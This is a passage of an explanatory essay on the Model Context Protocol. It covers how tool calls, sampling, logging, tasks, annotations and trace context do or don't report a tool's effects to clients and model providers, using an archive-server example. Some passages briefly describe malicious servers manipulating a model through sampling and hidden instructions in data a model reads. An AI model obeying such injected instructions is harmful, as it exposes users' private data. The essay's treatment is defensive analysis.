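| --- | --- |
| `name` | The tool's name |
| `arguments` | The values for the tool to use |
| `inputResponses` | The client's answers to anything the server requested earlier |
| `requestState` | Text that the server issued earlier and the client returns unchanged |
| `_meta` | The protocol version and the client's capabilities, plus optional items such as the client's name and trace context |

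None of these fields identifies the model or its provider. The client's name identifies the software, and an application that offers models from several companies would normally send the same name whichever model the user picked. If a call comes from Claude Code, the model is probably Claude, but the server can't determine whether Anthropic or Amazon ran it.

Developers can get around this privately. A client could add its own `_meta` entry, such as `com.example/model`, or a server's author could give a tool an argument called `model` and let the model fill it in. The first works only with servers that recognise the entry. The second gives the server whatever name the model writes, which may be wrong.

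Like the diagram of a tool call, other diagrams in the specification can give the impression that the model provider has a role in the protocol. One in the architecture chapter has a step labelled "Forward to AI", and others draw an arrow from the client to a participant called "LLM" (large language model). At that point, the sample code in the protocol's documentation for TypeScript developers contains only a comment telling the developer to send the messages to their LLM.

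### Providers help to write the rules

Model providers do have a say in how MCP develops. Soria Parra, who co-created MCP and still helps lead it, works at Anthropic and chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee, according to AI Engineer's *David Soria Parra*. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* identifies Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer, as a member of the MCP steering committee.

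These positions let Anthropic and OpenAI influence what future messages contain, but don't give them copies of the messages that other people's clients and servers exchange.

### The reasons the designers gave

Soria Parra has described the original problem as one of multiplication. In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl C when you have MCP* (2026), he recalled his frustration at copying material in and out of prompts. Several applications, such as code editors and Claude Desktop, needed access to several sources, such as files, databases and web search. If ten applications each need a connector for twenty services, developers have to write 200 connectors, but with a shared protocol they write only ten clients and twenty servers.

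He also said in an interview, *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (Soria Parra and Li, 2025), that MCP was meant to let people outside an application's development team extend it. Web Directions' *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, which summarises a conversation with both creators, likewise reports that they distinguished extending applications from extending models.

Model providers had already tried to solve the problem themselves, but Cooper told GitHub that their attempts, including function calling and plugins, "just didn't get much traction". GitHub adds that custom connections often broke when a new model came out. Cooper is a little harsh on function calling, since hosts still use it to get tool requests from models. The `tool_use` block in the archive example is Anthropic's version. But function calling covers only the exchange between the host and the provider,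 so a service built for one provider's format would need changes to work with another's.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) also notes that the server and client may use different providers. A server therefore can't simply request a model by name, because the client may not have access to it.

#### The Language Server Protocol

According to The Pragmatic Engineer, many of MCP's core ideas come from Microsoft's Language Server Protocol (LSP). Code editors once needed separate support for every programming language. Under LSP, a program called a language server analyses code in a particular language, and any editor that follows the protocol can use it. When a programmer looks up where a function is defined, the editor sends the request to the language server and displays the result.

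In *Fireside Chat*, Soria Parra says he worked on developer tools and related software at Facebook and Meta for ten years before joining Anthropic.

MCP's host corresponds to the editor in the Language Server Protocol (LSP), and its servers correspond to language servers. LSP has no counterpart to the model provider, because a request usually starts with something the programmer does in the editor. That may help explain why MCP has only two ends, though this is an inference. The resemblance is also limited, since a language server mostly provides information about code, while an MCP server may email customers because a model run by another company generated a request.

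#### What the stated reasons leave open

The host keeps the conversation and servers receive only what they need, but these principles restrict only the servers' access to information. The host usually sends most of the conversation to the model provider, so the principles can't explain why the provider isn't told about a tool's effects.

The compatibility argument explains more. If a server had to report to the model provider, its author would need to know which provider each host used, how to reach it and what format it accepted. The shared protocol would then no longer spare server authors from dealing with each provider separately. This too is an inference, because the designers gave reasons for standardising the connection between applications and services, but those reasons don't show that they decided to keep the effects of tool calls from providers.

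### Sampling, a route to the model through the client

An MCP feature called sampling lets a server obtain output from the host's model. The host makes the request through its own account with a model provider, so the server's operator doesn't need one.

Suppose the archive server wants a model to write the emails to the nine account owners. Under the current revision, the exchange works as follows:

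1. The client sends the `tools/call` request and lists `sampling` among its capabilities. If it doesn't, the server must not ask for sampling.
2. The server returns `input_required` with a request for model output inside the reply.
3. The host should show the request to the user, who can edit or refuse it.
4. The host chooses a model and sends it the request in the provider's format.
5. The host should show the model's answer to the user before passing it on.
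6. The client sends the tool call again with the answer attached.
7. The server finishes the job and returns the tool result, or asks for more output.

The server's reply in step 2 might look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "owner_email": {
      "method": "sampling/createMessage",
      "params": {
        "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": {"type": "text",
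          "text": "Tell Dana Ruiz that we are archiving 46 of her records."}}],
        "modelPreferences": {"hints": [{"name": "claude"}]},
        "maxTokens": 200}}},
  "requestState": "c3RlcDE"}}
```

The client's second call, without its `_meta` field, would then be:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "archive_records",
   "arguments": {"inactive_since": "2019-12-31"},
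   "inputResponses": {
     "owner_email": {
       "role": "assistant",
       "content": {"type": "text", "text": "Hello Dana, ..."},
       "model": "claude-example",
       "stopReason": "endTurn"}},
   "requestState": "c3RlcDE"}}
```

A tool call doesn't name the model, but a sampling answer must include a `model` field, so a server that uses sampling learns the name of the model that wrote the answer. That may not be the model that requested the tool, because the host can use a cheaper one for sampling. The name also doesn't show which company ran the model.

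In this version of the example, Anthropic would have received the sentence about Dana Ruiz, so its records would contain a clue about the emails, unlike in the original example. The clue would show only that someone wanted a draft, since the server could discard the text or send it to a different person. The sentence would also arrive under the role `user`, even though the server's code wrote it.

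If the manager refuses, the client doesn't have to send anything back. The server's log would then contain a `tools/call` request, an `input_required` reply and no second call.

#### Who chooses the model

The server can send model preferences, but the host chooses the model. The server rates the importance of cost, speed and intelligence from 0 to 1, and can suggest model names such as `claude`. In an example from the Model Context Protocol chapter, a client without access to Claude uses one of Google's Gemini models when the server requests a Claude model.

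The client must respect the limit on the answer's length, but it can change or ignore the server's system prompt (its general instructions to the model) without telling the server. The server's request may therefore differ from the provider's records because of changes the client made.

The request can also carry a `metadata` field, which the Model Context Protocol schema describes as something to pass through to the LLM provider. It is the closest thing in the schema to a field meant for the provider. A server could describe its actions there, but the client can drop the field, and the provider decides which contents it accepts. The server also sends the field before the tool call has finished, so it couldn't cover what happened afterwards.

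#### Tools inside a sampling request

A server can include tool definitions in a sampling request if the client supports this. If the model's response contains a call to one of those tools, the server runs the tool and sends the result back in another sampling request. The tools don't have to appear in the server's regular tool list.

In the specification's weather example, the model requests the weather in Paris and London, and the server looks up both. The client sends three `tools/call` requests, all attempts at the same outer call, and none of them names the weather tool. An investigator who counted `tools/call` entries would find three calls to one tool, although the server ran a different tool twice. The weather requests and results are in the sampling messages, which the host forwards to the model provider.

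### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

Kurtis Van Gent, one of MCP's core maintainers, proposed deprecating sampling in April 2026, along with protocol logging and a feature called roots, which tells servers which folders to work in. The maintainers accepted the proposal, known as SEP-2577, for the July revision. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), he gives three main reasons for dropping sampling:

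- **Complexity:** a client needs approval screens, rules for choosing a model, security measures and support for repeated tool use.
- **Low adoption:** few clients support sampling, although it has been in the specification since November 2024.
- **An alternative:** a server can call a model provider's API directly and control which model it uses.

Van Gent also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features, because a malicious server could use it to manipulate the model or extract data through the client. The `includeContext` option let a server request context from every connected server, although the client could refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that servers shouldn't see into each other, and the maintainers have separately deprecated those settings.

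Removing sampling closes that route into the conversation. A server can still send its own data to a model by calling a provider directly, which bypasses the approval screens recommended for sampling. In the archive example, the manager could have seen the draft to Dana Ruiz before the server used it. With a direct call, the manager doesn't see the draft unless the server's author has built another way to ask for her approval.

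In *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, Dumbris (2026) saw the proposals as narrowing MCP to a lean layer for calling tools. When sampling is eventually removed, the mandatory `model` field and the provider's `metadata` field will go too, so the specification will involve model providers even less than it does now.

That can't happen before 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *CreateSamplingMessageResult*. The maintainers plan to publish revisions each March and September, so the first scheduled opportunity is September 2027. Even then, a client and server that both support an older revision could keep using it.

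### Does sampling still work?

The specification still allows sampling under the 2026-07-28 revision, but Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for Python developers, warns that a sampling function fails on current connections. Both are correct because they describe different ways of sending the request.

Under earlier revisions, a server could interrupt a tool call by sending the client a separate `sampling/createMessage` request. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) states that the current revision no longer supports such requests. The server must instead put the sampling request inside an `input_required` reply, as in the archive example. The Python function `ctx.session.create_message()` still uses the old method. A current connection has no channel for requests from server to client, so the function gives a deprecation warning and then an error.

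| How the server asks for model output | Revision 2025-11-25 | Revision 2026-07-28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a separate request to the client | Works if the client supports sampling | Fails |
| Inside an `input_required` reply | Not available | Works if the client supports sampling, but deprecated |

Elsewhere, the Python documentation states that sampling still works on every version its software supports, which is true if the developer uses the right method for each version.

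The difference matters when a new client connects to a server running old code. Suppose the archive server archives the records and then calls the old Python function to draft the emails. On a current connection the function fails, and the tool may return an error even though it has already archived 412 records.

In older logs, `sampling/createMessage` is the method of a message from the server. In current logs, it appears inside the body of a reply, so a search will miss it if the log records only method names.

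### A second provider that the first can't see

The maintainers now advise server authors to call a provider's API directly when their server needs a model. Servers could always do this, and some probably did because so few clients supported sampling.

Suppose the IT department gives the archive server an OpenAI account and uses an OpenAI model to write the nine emails. The manager's conversation is still with Claude. The records would then divide as follows:

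| Company | What it receives |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The manager's request, Claude's request for the tool and "Archived 412 records." |
| OpenAI | The account owners' names, the instructions for the emails and the drafts |

Anthropic wouldn't learn that OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI wouldn't learn that a request from Claude had led to the drafts. OpenAI's customer is the IT department, so OpenAI's records might not include the manager's name. The two companies could also keep data for different lengths of time, and the assistant maker's agreement with Anthropic wouldn't bind OpenAI.

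Using the same provider twice wouldn't necessarily help. If the server called Claude through the IT department's own account, Anthropic would hold the two sets of records under different customers. Unless the software had passed on a shared identifier, Anthropic would have to match the records by time and content.

An investigator who relies on the host to identify the model providers involved may therefore miss one. An environment variable such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` in the server's configuration points to a second provider, and that provider's invoices to the server operator may show how much the server used it.

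### Whether providers should learn about effects

MCP could have included an upstream report, a message to the model provider describing what a tool call did. Readers mostly have to infer the arguments for and against one from the protocol's design and the providers' own policies.

#### The case for leaving providers out

Privacy is the most obvious reason. A hospital might let a model ask for a patient's next appointment while its server reads the whole medical record to find the date. The host sends the provider only that date. If the server had to report everything it read or changed, the report could disclose the rest of the record.

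A less intrusive report might state only that the tool read one record and changed none, and many hosts already send the provider full tool results. But even sparse reports can be revealing when the provider receives them from thousands of customers. For example, it might infer from a sudden rise in calls to a redundancy-planning tool that a business was about to cut jobs.

Commercial secrecy raises a similar problem, because model providers sell applications that compete with their customers' products. Cursor can use Claude models but competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so detailed reports from Cursor's servers would show Anthropic how a rival's tools behave. Contracts can restrict how the provider uses such data, but the customer would have to trust it to comply. The provider already sees the tool definitions and arguments, so reports would add to an existing exposure.

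Requiring a report to the model provider would also make it harder to choose a model freely. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no outside provider to notify. Another company might use three providers in one conversation, and the server would have no way to determine which of them should receive the report.

Sampling shows that this last problem has a technical solution. A server could use the host's model without knowing which provider it came from, because the host handled the connection. A server could send a report to the provider through the host in the same way, and a host with no outside provider could keep the report. The free choice of model is therefore a good argument against requiring servers to contact providers directly, but a weaker one against an optional report through the host.

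#### The case for telling them

Anthropic retains data from its Covered Models because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The same reasoning could apply to the effects of tool calls. Suppose tools at forty companies each send a small export to the same storage account. Each company sees one ordinary upload, and the account's address may be in the server's code, which the model never reads. A provider that received reports from all forty companies might notice the pattern.

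The weakness of this argument is that the reports would come from the servers. The developer who added a secret recipient to `postmark-mcp` is unlikely to have written code to report it. If the person misusing the model also controls the server, that person can put anything in the report. Reporting would help more when someone misuses an honest server that belongs to somebody else, but the provider already receives the tool-call arguments, which may reveal much of that misuse.

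Investigating accidents is a better reason. If Claude had generated the wrong date and the archive server had removed 412 active customers from view, the server's report would probably be accurate, because nobody had tried to hide anything. The report could help Anthropic find similar mistakes in other conversations and correct the model.

The customer can send Anthropic the evidence after an accident, without reporting every successful call, if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the IT department discovers it after six weeks, Anthropic may have deleted the conversation and have nothing to compare with the customer's evidence.

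These arguments are strong against a compulsory report to the provider but much weaker against an optional one that the host can inspect and limit. Developers would still need to support an optional report. Sampling also required clients to build approval screens and security measures, and after nearly two years few had done so.

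## Which messages could report a tool's effects, and where they end

MCP has no message designed to report a tool's effects, but a server can describe them in several messages meant for other purposes. In the archive example, the server archived 412 records, emailed 9 account owners and copied 38 MB of data to an outside company, but reported only the archived records in its tool result. The server's author could have included the emails and the copy without breaking any rule.

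Under the July revision, only clients send requests, according to the Model Context Protocol overview. Servers send results, errors and notifications (one-way messages). The table covers the messages that the Model Context Protocol schema lets a server send, except housekeeping notices such as subscription confirmations. It also includes the official Tasks extension, which handles long jobs.

| Message | What it carries | Could it describe an effect? | Must the server send it? | Who receives it |
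| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool result: `content` | Text, images, audio, files or links to files | Yes | Yes, but the list can be empty | Client |
| Tool result: `structuredContent` | Any JSON data | Yes | Only if the tool has an output schema | Client |
| Tool result: `isError` | True or false | Only that the tool failed | No, and the client assumes success without it | Client |
| Tool result: `_meta` | Extra data under named keys | Yes, to a client that knows the key | No | Client |
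| Protocol error | A code, a short message and optional data | Yes | Yes, if the call fails without a result | Client |
| Progress notification | A number, with an optional total and message | Yes, in the message | No, and only if the client asked | Client |
| Log message | A severity level and any JSON data | Yes | No, and only if the client asked | Client |
| Resource-change notification | The address of something that changed | Only that it changed | No, and only if the client subscribed | Client |
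| `input_required` reply | Questions for the user or other requests to the client | Yes, usually before the effect | Only if the server needs input | Client, and often the user through it |
| Reply about a task | A status and, later, a result or error | Yes, once the job ends | Only if the server has created a task | Client |
| Reply to another request, such as reading a file | Whatever the client requested | Yes, if the server offers a record of its actions | Only if the client asks | Client |

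### Results and errors

Suppose the archive tool has no output schema. This reply would be valid whatever the tool had done:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": []}}
```

The client would treat the call as successful, because a missing `isError` field counts as `false`.

A server can give more detail by returning a link to a file it changed, with the file's size and last-modified time. The schema also lets a server add its own fields to a result, so an author could define an `effects` field, or put the same data in `_meta` under a key such as `com.example/effects`. Either works if one organisation writes both the client and the server, but an off-the-shelf client won't use a field it wasn't written to handle.

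Protocol errors can also describe effects. The Model Context Protocol schema recommends a single short sentence for the message, and its own example is just "Internal error". However, the optional `data` field can hold anything. If the archive server failed partway through the emails, it could return this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "error": {
  "code": -32603,
  "message": "Internal error",
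  "data": {"archived": 412, "owners_emailed": 4}}}
```

The author would have had to write code that counted the changed records and still ran after the failure. Without that code, the client receives only a two-word message, which doesn't indicate that 412 records have changed.

### Messages before the result

#### Progress notifications

A client can ask for progress updates by including a `progressToken` in its request. The server doesn't have to send any. If the archive server counted each record, email and upload as one step, it would have 422 steps, and a late update might be:

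```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/progress", "params": {
  "progressToken": "archive-7",
  "progress": 421, "total": 422,
  "message": "Emailed 9 account owners"}}
```

The emails appear only in the optional `message`. Without it, the client learns that the job is nearly finished but not what the job is. A host could use the numbers to draw a progress bar without saving the text, so the server may have sent a message even if the host's records don't contain one.

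#### Questions for the user

Before archiving anything, the server could have returned `input_required` with a question for the manager: "This will email 9 account owners and copy 38 MB to an outside company. Continue?" MCP calls this elicitation. It would have been the most useful disclosure in the example, because she would have seen it in time to refuse.

In a log, the client's answer shows whether she accepted, explicitly refused (`decline`) or closed the question without choosing (`cancel`). The server can also send her to a web page, whose contents won't be in the MCP messages. A sampling request, which asks for model output, can also contain clues about effects, as the draft email to Dana Ruiz did.

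An `input_required` reply may also include `requestState`, the text that the client returns unchanged with its next attempt. In one of the schema's examples, this is a base64 string that decodes to a progress of 50% and a state of "processing". Decoding such a string may show an investigator how far a job had got, unless the server's author encrypted it.

These questions lost their `_meta` field by accident in the July schema. The next revision restores it, according to the Model Context Protocol draft changelog. The reply that carries the questions has its own `_meta` field, so a server can put extra details there in the meantime.

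### Notifications that a resource changed

MCP servers can offer resources, which are files or other data that a client can read by address. A client can subscribe to a resource with a `subscriptions/listen` request, and the server confirms which subscriptions it accepts.

If the archive server offered its list of active customers as a resource, it could send this notification after archiving the 412 records:

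```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/resources/updated",
 "params": {
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/subscriptionId": "listen-1"},
   "uri": "crm://customers/active"}}
```

The notification has no field for the old or new contents, and its identifier refers to the subscription rather than the tool call. If a colleague edited the list at the same moment, the client couldn't tell which change had triggered the notification. The client could reread the list and compare it with an earlier copy to see what had changed, but not who had changed it.

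Unlike most of the other messages, subscriptions can stay open after a tool call ends. If the server queued the archiving for midnight and returned a result at noon, a notification could still arrive when the records changed.

The server's author chooses what to offer as a resource, so the emails and the copy at the storage company would trigger no notification unless the author had created resources for them. An author could offer the server's activity log as a resource, which would let the client read about every effect, but the specification doesn't require this.

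### Log messages after the July revision

MCP provided log messages so that servers could report on their work as they did it. The July revision restricted these messages and began phasing them out.

Under the previous revision, a client sent `logging/setLevel` to choose how much detail it wanted. The current revision has no such request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the client now has to ask for log messages in each request for which it wants them, by adding a field to `_meta`:

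```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/logLevel": "info"}
```

If a tool call included this field, the archive server could send the following message before its result:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/message", "params": {
  "level": "info",
  "logger": "storage",
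  "data": {"action": "upload", "megabytes": 38}}}
```

Four rules affect what an investigator might find:

- **The request:** the server must not send log messages for a request without the `logLevel` field. With the field, it may send them but doesn't have to.
- **The level:** there are eight levels, from `debug` to `emergency`, and the client receives only messages at or above the one it chose. A client that asked for `warning` would miss an upload logged as `info`.
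- **The timing:** log messages travel on the same response stream as the result and must come before it. They can't report an upload that starts an hour later.
- **The contents:** log messages must not contain passwords, personal identifying information or internal details that could help an attacker. The server could report that it had emailed nine people, but not their names.

If a host's records contain no log messages for a call, the investigator should first check whether the request included the field. A client has to add the field deliberately, so its absence will usually be the explanation.

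A misspelt log level, such as `information`, can also prevent log messages from being sent. The specification recommends that servers reject the request with error `-32602`, but Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, a page for Ruby developers, describes software that carries out the request and sends no log messages.

#### Why the maintainers deprecated logging

Van Gent argues that developers already have better tools for this. A local server can write to standard error, and any server can use OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. He also thinks the protocol's logging feature isn't useful enough to justify the extra work for everyone who writes a client or server. Logging raised few security concerns, unlike sampling.

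Under his proposal, deprecation wouldn't change how the messages worked. But another proposal removed `logging/setLevel` in the same revision, so the Model Context Protocol changelog is a little misleading where it describes the deprecated features as "fully functional". That is true only for clients that use the new field. Older clients and servers can still use `logging/setLevel` under the 2025-11-25 revision.

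According to the Model Context Protocol registry of deprecated features, logging, like sampling, will stay in the specification until at least the first revision published on or after 28 July 2027. The Core Maintainers may keep it longer.

The suggested replacements don't send the information where MCP logging does. Standard error reaches the host only from a local server, and OpenTelemetry records go wherever the operator sends them. Once logging is removed from MCP, a remote server will have no standard message for sending this kind of commentary to its client. The loss may be small, since Van Gent thought logging had little value.

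### Replies under the Tasks extension

Some jobs take too long for a client to wait for the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension that lets a server answer a tool call with a task, which is a receipt for unfinished work. The client then sends `tasks/get` requests to check on the job and eventually receives the tool result or an error.

The client has to declare that it supports tasks, but the server decides whether to create one for a particular call. If it does, its first reply has a `resultType` of `task` and includes an identifier, a status and a suggested interval between checks. The example in the *Tasks Tutorial*, an independent guide, uses an interval of one second and a task lifetime of five minutes.

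An investigator who finds a `task` reply to a tool call should therefore look for later `tasks/get` requests with the same `taskId`. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# developers also describes a `notifications/tasks` message that a server can use to send status updates unprompted.

The final status is easy to misread:

| Status | What the client receives | What may have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
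| `completed` | The tool result | The tool succeeded, or it failed and the result has `isError` set to `true` |
| `failed` | A protocol error | The tool may have changed something before the failure |
| `cancelled` | Neither a result nor an error, but possibly a status message | The tool may have done part of the work |

According to the Model Context Protocol guide to the extension, servers should honour a request to cancel a task when they can, but the task may still finish normally.

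Under the previous revision, a client could ask a server to list its tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that once the protocol became stateless, tasks had no natural session to belong to, and the redesigned extension has no `tasks/list` request. A client that loses a task's identifier therefore has no standard way to recover the result, even if the server has finished the work.

### Tool annotations are made before the call

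A tool's definition can include annotations that describe how the tool behaves. A client usually receives them before it makes any call, so they can describe what a tool might do but not what it did. There are four hints about behaviour:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not just add to them | `true` |
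| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside people or systems | `true` |

The second and third hints matter only if the tool isn't read-only.

By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that may change things, destroy data, repeat its effects if called again and contact outside systems. This worst-case assumption is sensible for safety but gives an investigator no information about the tool, since a calculator's `add` function would get the same description if its author had left out the hints.

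An honest author of the archive tool would set `openWorldHint` to `true`, because the tool sends data to a storage company. The manager still couldn't learn from the hint that nine people would get an email. The hint's meaning also depends on where the server runs. A Model Context Protocol blog post of March 2026 points out that "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside a single computer.

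#### Whether clients should believe them

Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can claim to be read-only and still delete files.

Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned during the original review how a client could use a hint it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the tool's display title. The final rule is a compromise that lets each client decide how much weight to give these annotations.

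Annotations can still explain why a person never approved a call. A client may skip the confirmation prompt if a trusted server marks a tool as read-only. If records changed anyway, the investigator should compare the saved tool definition with the tool's code. The annotation may have been wrong from the start, or a developer may have changed the code without updating the annotation.

#### Proposals for more hints

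The same blog post listed five proposals for further annotations:

| Proposal | Number | Status in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust and sensitivity annotations | 1913 | Draft |
| Annotations for governance and user experience | 1984 | Draft |
| `unsafeOutputHint` | 1561 | Proposal |
| `secretHint` | 1560 | Proposal |
| `trustedHint` | 1487 | Proposal |

None of them had entered the protocol by November 2026, when its draft schema still listed only a display title and the original four hints.

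GitHub and OpenAI wrote the trust and sensitivity proposal after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. Several of the proposals are meant to show when a conversation combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can exploit that combination by hiding instructions in something the model reads, such as a calendar event. No annotation on a single tool can reveal this risk, because it depends on which other tools are in use.

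The agenda of a working group on annotations includes whether to allow them on tool responses as well as tool definitions. A response annotation could record that a particular call sent data outside the company. This would be closer to an effect report than anything in the current schema, but it would still depend on the server's honesty.

### An output schema that lists effects

The author of a tool can already promise to list its effects by defining an output schema. The archive tool's definition could include this:

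```json
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["effects"],
  "properties": {
    "effects": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["action", "count"],
        "properties": {
          "action": {"enum": ["archived", "emailed", "copied"]},
          "count": {"type": "integer"}}}}}}
```

The server would then have to return an `effects` list with every successful result. Each entry would need one of the three permitted actions and a whole number. For the original call, an accurate list would be:

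```json
"structuredContent": {"effects": [
  {"action": "archived", "count": 412},
  {"action": "emailed", "count": 9},
  {"action": "copied", "count": 1}]}
```

A client that checks the data against the schema would catch a missing list, or a count written as "nine". But it would also accept this:

```json
"structuredContent": {"effects": [
  {"action": "archived", "count": 412}]}
```

The second list passes validation even though it leaves out the emails and the copy, and an empty list would pass too. The author could tighten the schema to require all three actions, but the server could still report zero emails. Validation checks the list against the schema, not the mail system, so it can't establish whether the list is true.

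A strict schema can reject an accurate report. If a later version of the tool deleted a record and reported `deleted`, the check would fail because that action isn't on the schema's permitted list.

The client can't impose a schema either. The server supplies the output schema as part of the tool's definition, so whoever writes the schema usually also writes the code that has to follow it. A company could refuse to install servers that lack an effects list, but that would be its own policy, not a rule of MCP. If the server crashes and returns a protocol error, the schema doesn't apply, because an error has no `structuredContent` field.

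Even so, such a list would help with honest servers. A host could show the manager a warning whenever the `emailed` count was above zero, which is much harder to do reliably with free text. However, the list might not reach the model or its provider, since many hosts pass on only the text.

### The advice to keep an audit log

The Model Context Protocol chapter on tools ends its security advice by recommending that clients log tool use for audit purposes. It gives no further detail, so a client could follow the advice by saving every argument and result for ten years, or by recording only the name of each tool and deleting the record after a week.

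The recommendation is also addressed to the client, which sees less of the effects than the server does. The archive server could record the emails and the upload, but the chapter's security list for servers doesn't mention audit logs. It requires servers to check their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. A server operator can meet all four requirements without logging tool calls.

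The chapter doesn't recommend sending the client's audit log to anyone. The log stays with whoever runs the host unless they decide to share it.

### What a server may tell, what it must tell, and whom

The specification permits a server to tell the client almost anything about a tool's effects. The server can describe them in the result, an error's `data` field, a progress message or a question to the user. Log messages are the main exception, because the client must request them and they must leave out personal data.

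It obliges the server to tell the client very little. Unless the client cancels the call, the server has to answer it in one of these ways:

- A result needs a `resultType` and a `content` list, which may be empty. If the tool has an output schema, the result also needs data in the right form.
- An error needs a code and a message.
- If the server needs more input, its reply has to contain a request for that input, a `requestState` or both.
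- If the client supports tasks, the server can return a task and supply the result or error later.

None of these has to mention an effect unless the server's author wrote an output schema that requires it. A server should set `isError` to `true` if the tool fails, but it breaks no rule about the contents of its reply if it archives the records and doesn't mention the emails.

Neither the schema nor the Tasks extension defines a message from a server to the model provider. A new extension could add a report of a tool's effects, since extensions can introduce their own result types. That report would reach the provider only if the extension's designers also specified how to deliver it.

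Tool results seem to contradict this. If the archive server had returned "Archived 412 records, emailed 9 account owners and copied 38 MB to the storage company," and the assistant had passed that sentence to Claude, Anthropic would have received a full account of the effects. Providers routinely learn about tools' effects this way.

But the MCP message would still have ended at the client, and the assistant's code would have written the separate message to Anthropic. The specification recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model, which is the closest it comes to a request that anyone inform the provider. Yet the recommendation applies equally to a model that a hospital runs on its own computers, where no outside company would receive the error.

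When the provider runs the client, as Anthropic does with its connector, the provider receives the MCP message in its role as client.

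## Records that can be kept outside the protocol's messages

The archive server's result didn't list the nine emails or the 38 MB upload, but the mail system probably logged the emails and the storage company probably logged the upload. Someone who wants a record of effects can collect such entries from each program and service involved. The entries are hard to join because every program numbers its own.

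### Following one trace

Trace context gives programs working on the same job a shared identifier. The program that starts the job generates the identifier, and each program passes it to the next. The records with that identifier form a trace. Each record, called a span, covers one step of the job and includes its start and end times.

The Model Context Protocol proposal on trace context, now final, documents three keys for the `_meta` field. The archive call might include them like this:

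```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01",
  "tracestate": "examplevendor=a1",
  "baggage": "department=sales"}
```

`traceparent` has a fixed format with four parts, as OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, explains:

- `00` is the version of the format.
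- The 32 characters starting `4bf9` identify the whole trace.
- The 16 characters starting `00f0` identify the sender's span, so the receiver can record which step led to its own.
- `01` is a flag that marks the trace for recording.

`tracestate` holds extra details for particular monitoring products. `baggage` holds labels that a developer wants to pass to later programs, such as a department name. The assistant could put `toolu_01` in `baggage`, and the IT department could then match its log to Anthropic's record of the request without comparing times. Later programs may belong to other companies, so `baggage` is a poor place for customers' names.

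If every program cooperated, the archive call would produce spans like these:

| Program | Step | Span it follows from | Who chooses where the record goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | Handle the manager's request | None | The assistant's maker or user |
| Client | Call `archive_records` | The host's span | The assistant's maker or user |
| Server | Run `archive_records` | The client's span | The IT department |
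| Server | Upload 38 MB | The server's first span | The IT department |
| Storage company | Receive the upload | The server's upload span | The storage company |

The last hop doesn't use MCP. The server would send an ordinary web request with a new `traceparent` header, which would contain the same trace identifier and the server's own span identifier.

The Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate describes the result as a single tree of spans that runs from the host to whatever the server calls. A single company can achieve this internally by sending all its spans to one store. In the archive example, three organisations would each hold part of the tree, and the storage company has little reason to send its internal records to a customer's monitoring system. The investigator would have to ask each organisation for the entries with that trace identifier. Anthropic would hold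 none of these spans unless somebody sent them to it.

#### Where traces break

Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, a page for Python developers, explains that every server built with the official Python kit creates a span for each message it handles. But "nobody is collecting them" until the operator installs an exporter, the component that sends spans to a store. An operator can therefore truthfully say that a server has tracing even if no records have been kept.

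The default span also contains little detail. It gives the method, the tool's name, the protocol version, the request's identifier and whether the call failed. The page lists no field for the arguments or the result. A default trace might show that `archive_records` ran for 40 seconds without an error, but it would show the emails only if the server's author, or the mail software the server uses, had created spans for them.

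Other kits leave more work to the server's author. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby kit gives the author the three keys, but the author must connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has to modify the internals of the Python kit's 1.x versions to join some server spans to the client's trace, while the 2.x versions join them without such changes.

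If the server ignores the identifiers, the host's spans stop at the tool call. The server may still record its own work, but under an unrelated identifier, and the storage company receives nothing that connects the upload to the manager's request. The investigator again has to compare times and arguments. That may be enough for one large archive job when there are few other calls, but it's much less reliable for a tool that handles hundreds of similar calls an hour.

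A gateway can also break the trace. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* says that its ContextForge gateway passes along trace context and baggage in non-pooled sessions, which it doesn't keep for reuse. The gateway's settings are worth checking before anyone blames the server for a missing link.

Even an unbroken trace is only a set of unverified reports that share an identifier. Trace context has no authentication, so any client can send any `traceparent`, and a dishonest server can pass the identifier along without creating a span for the upload.

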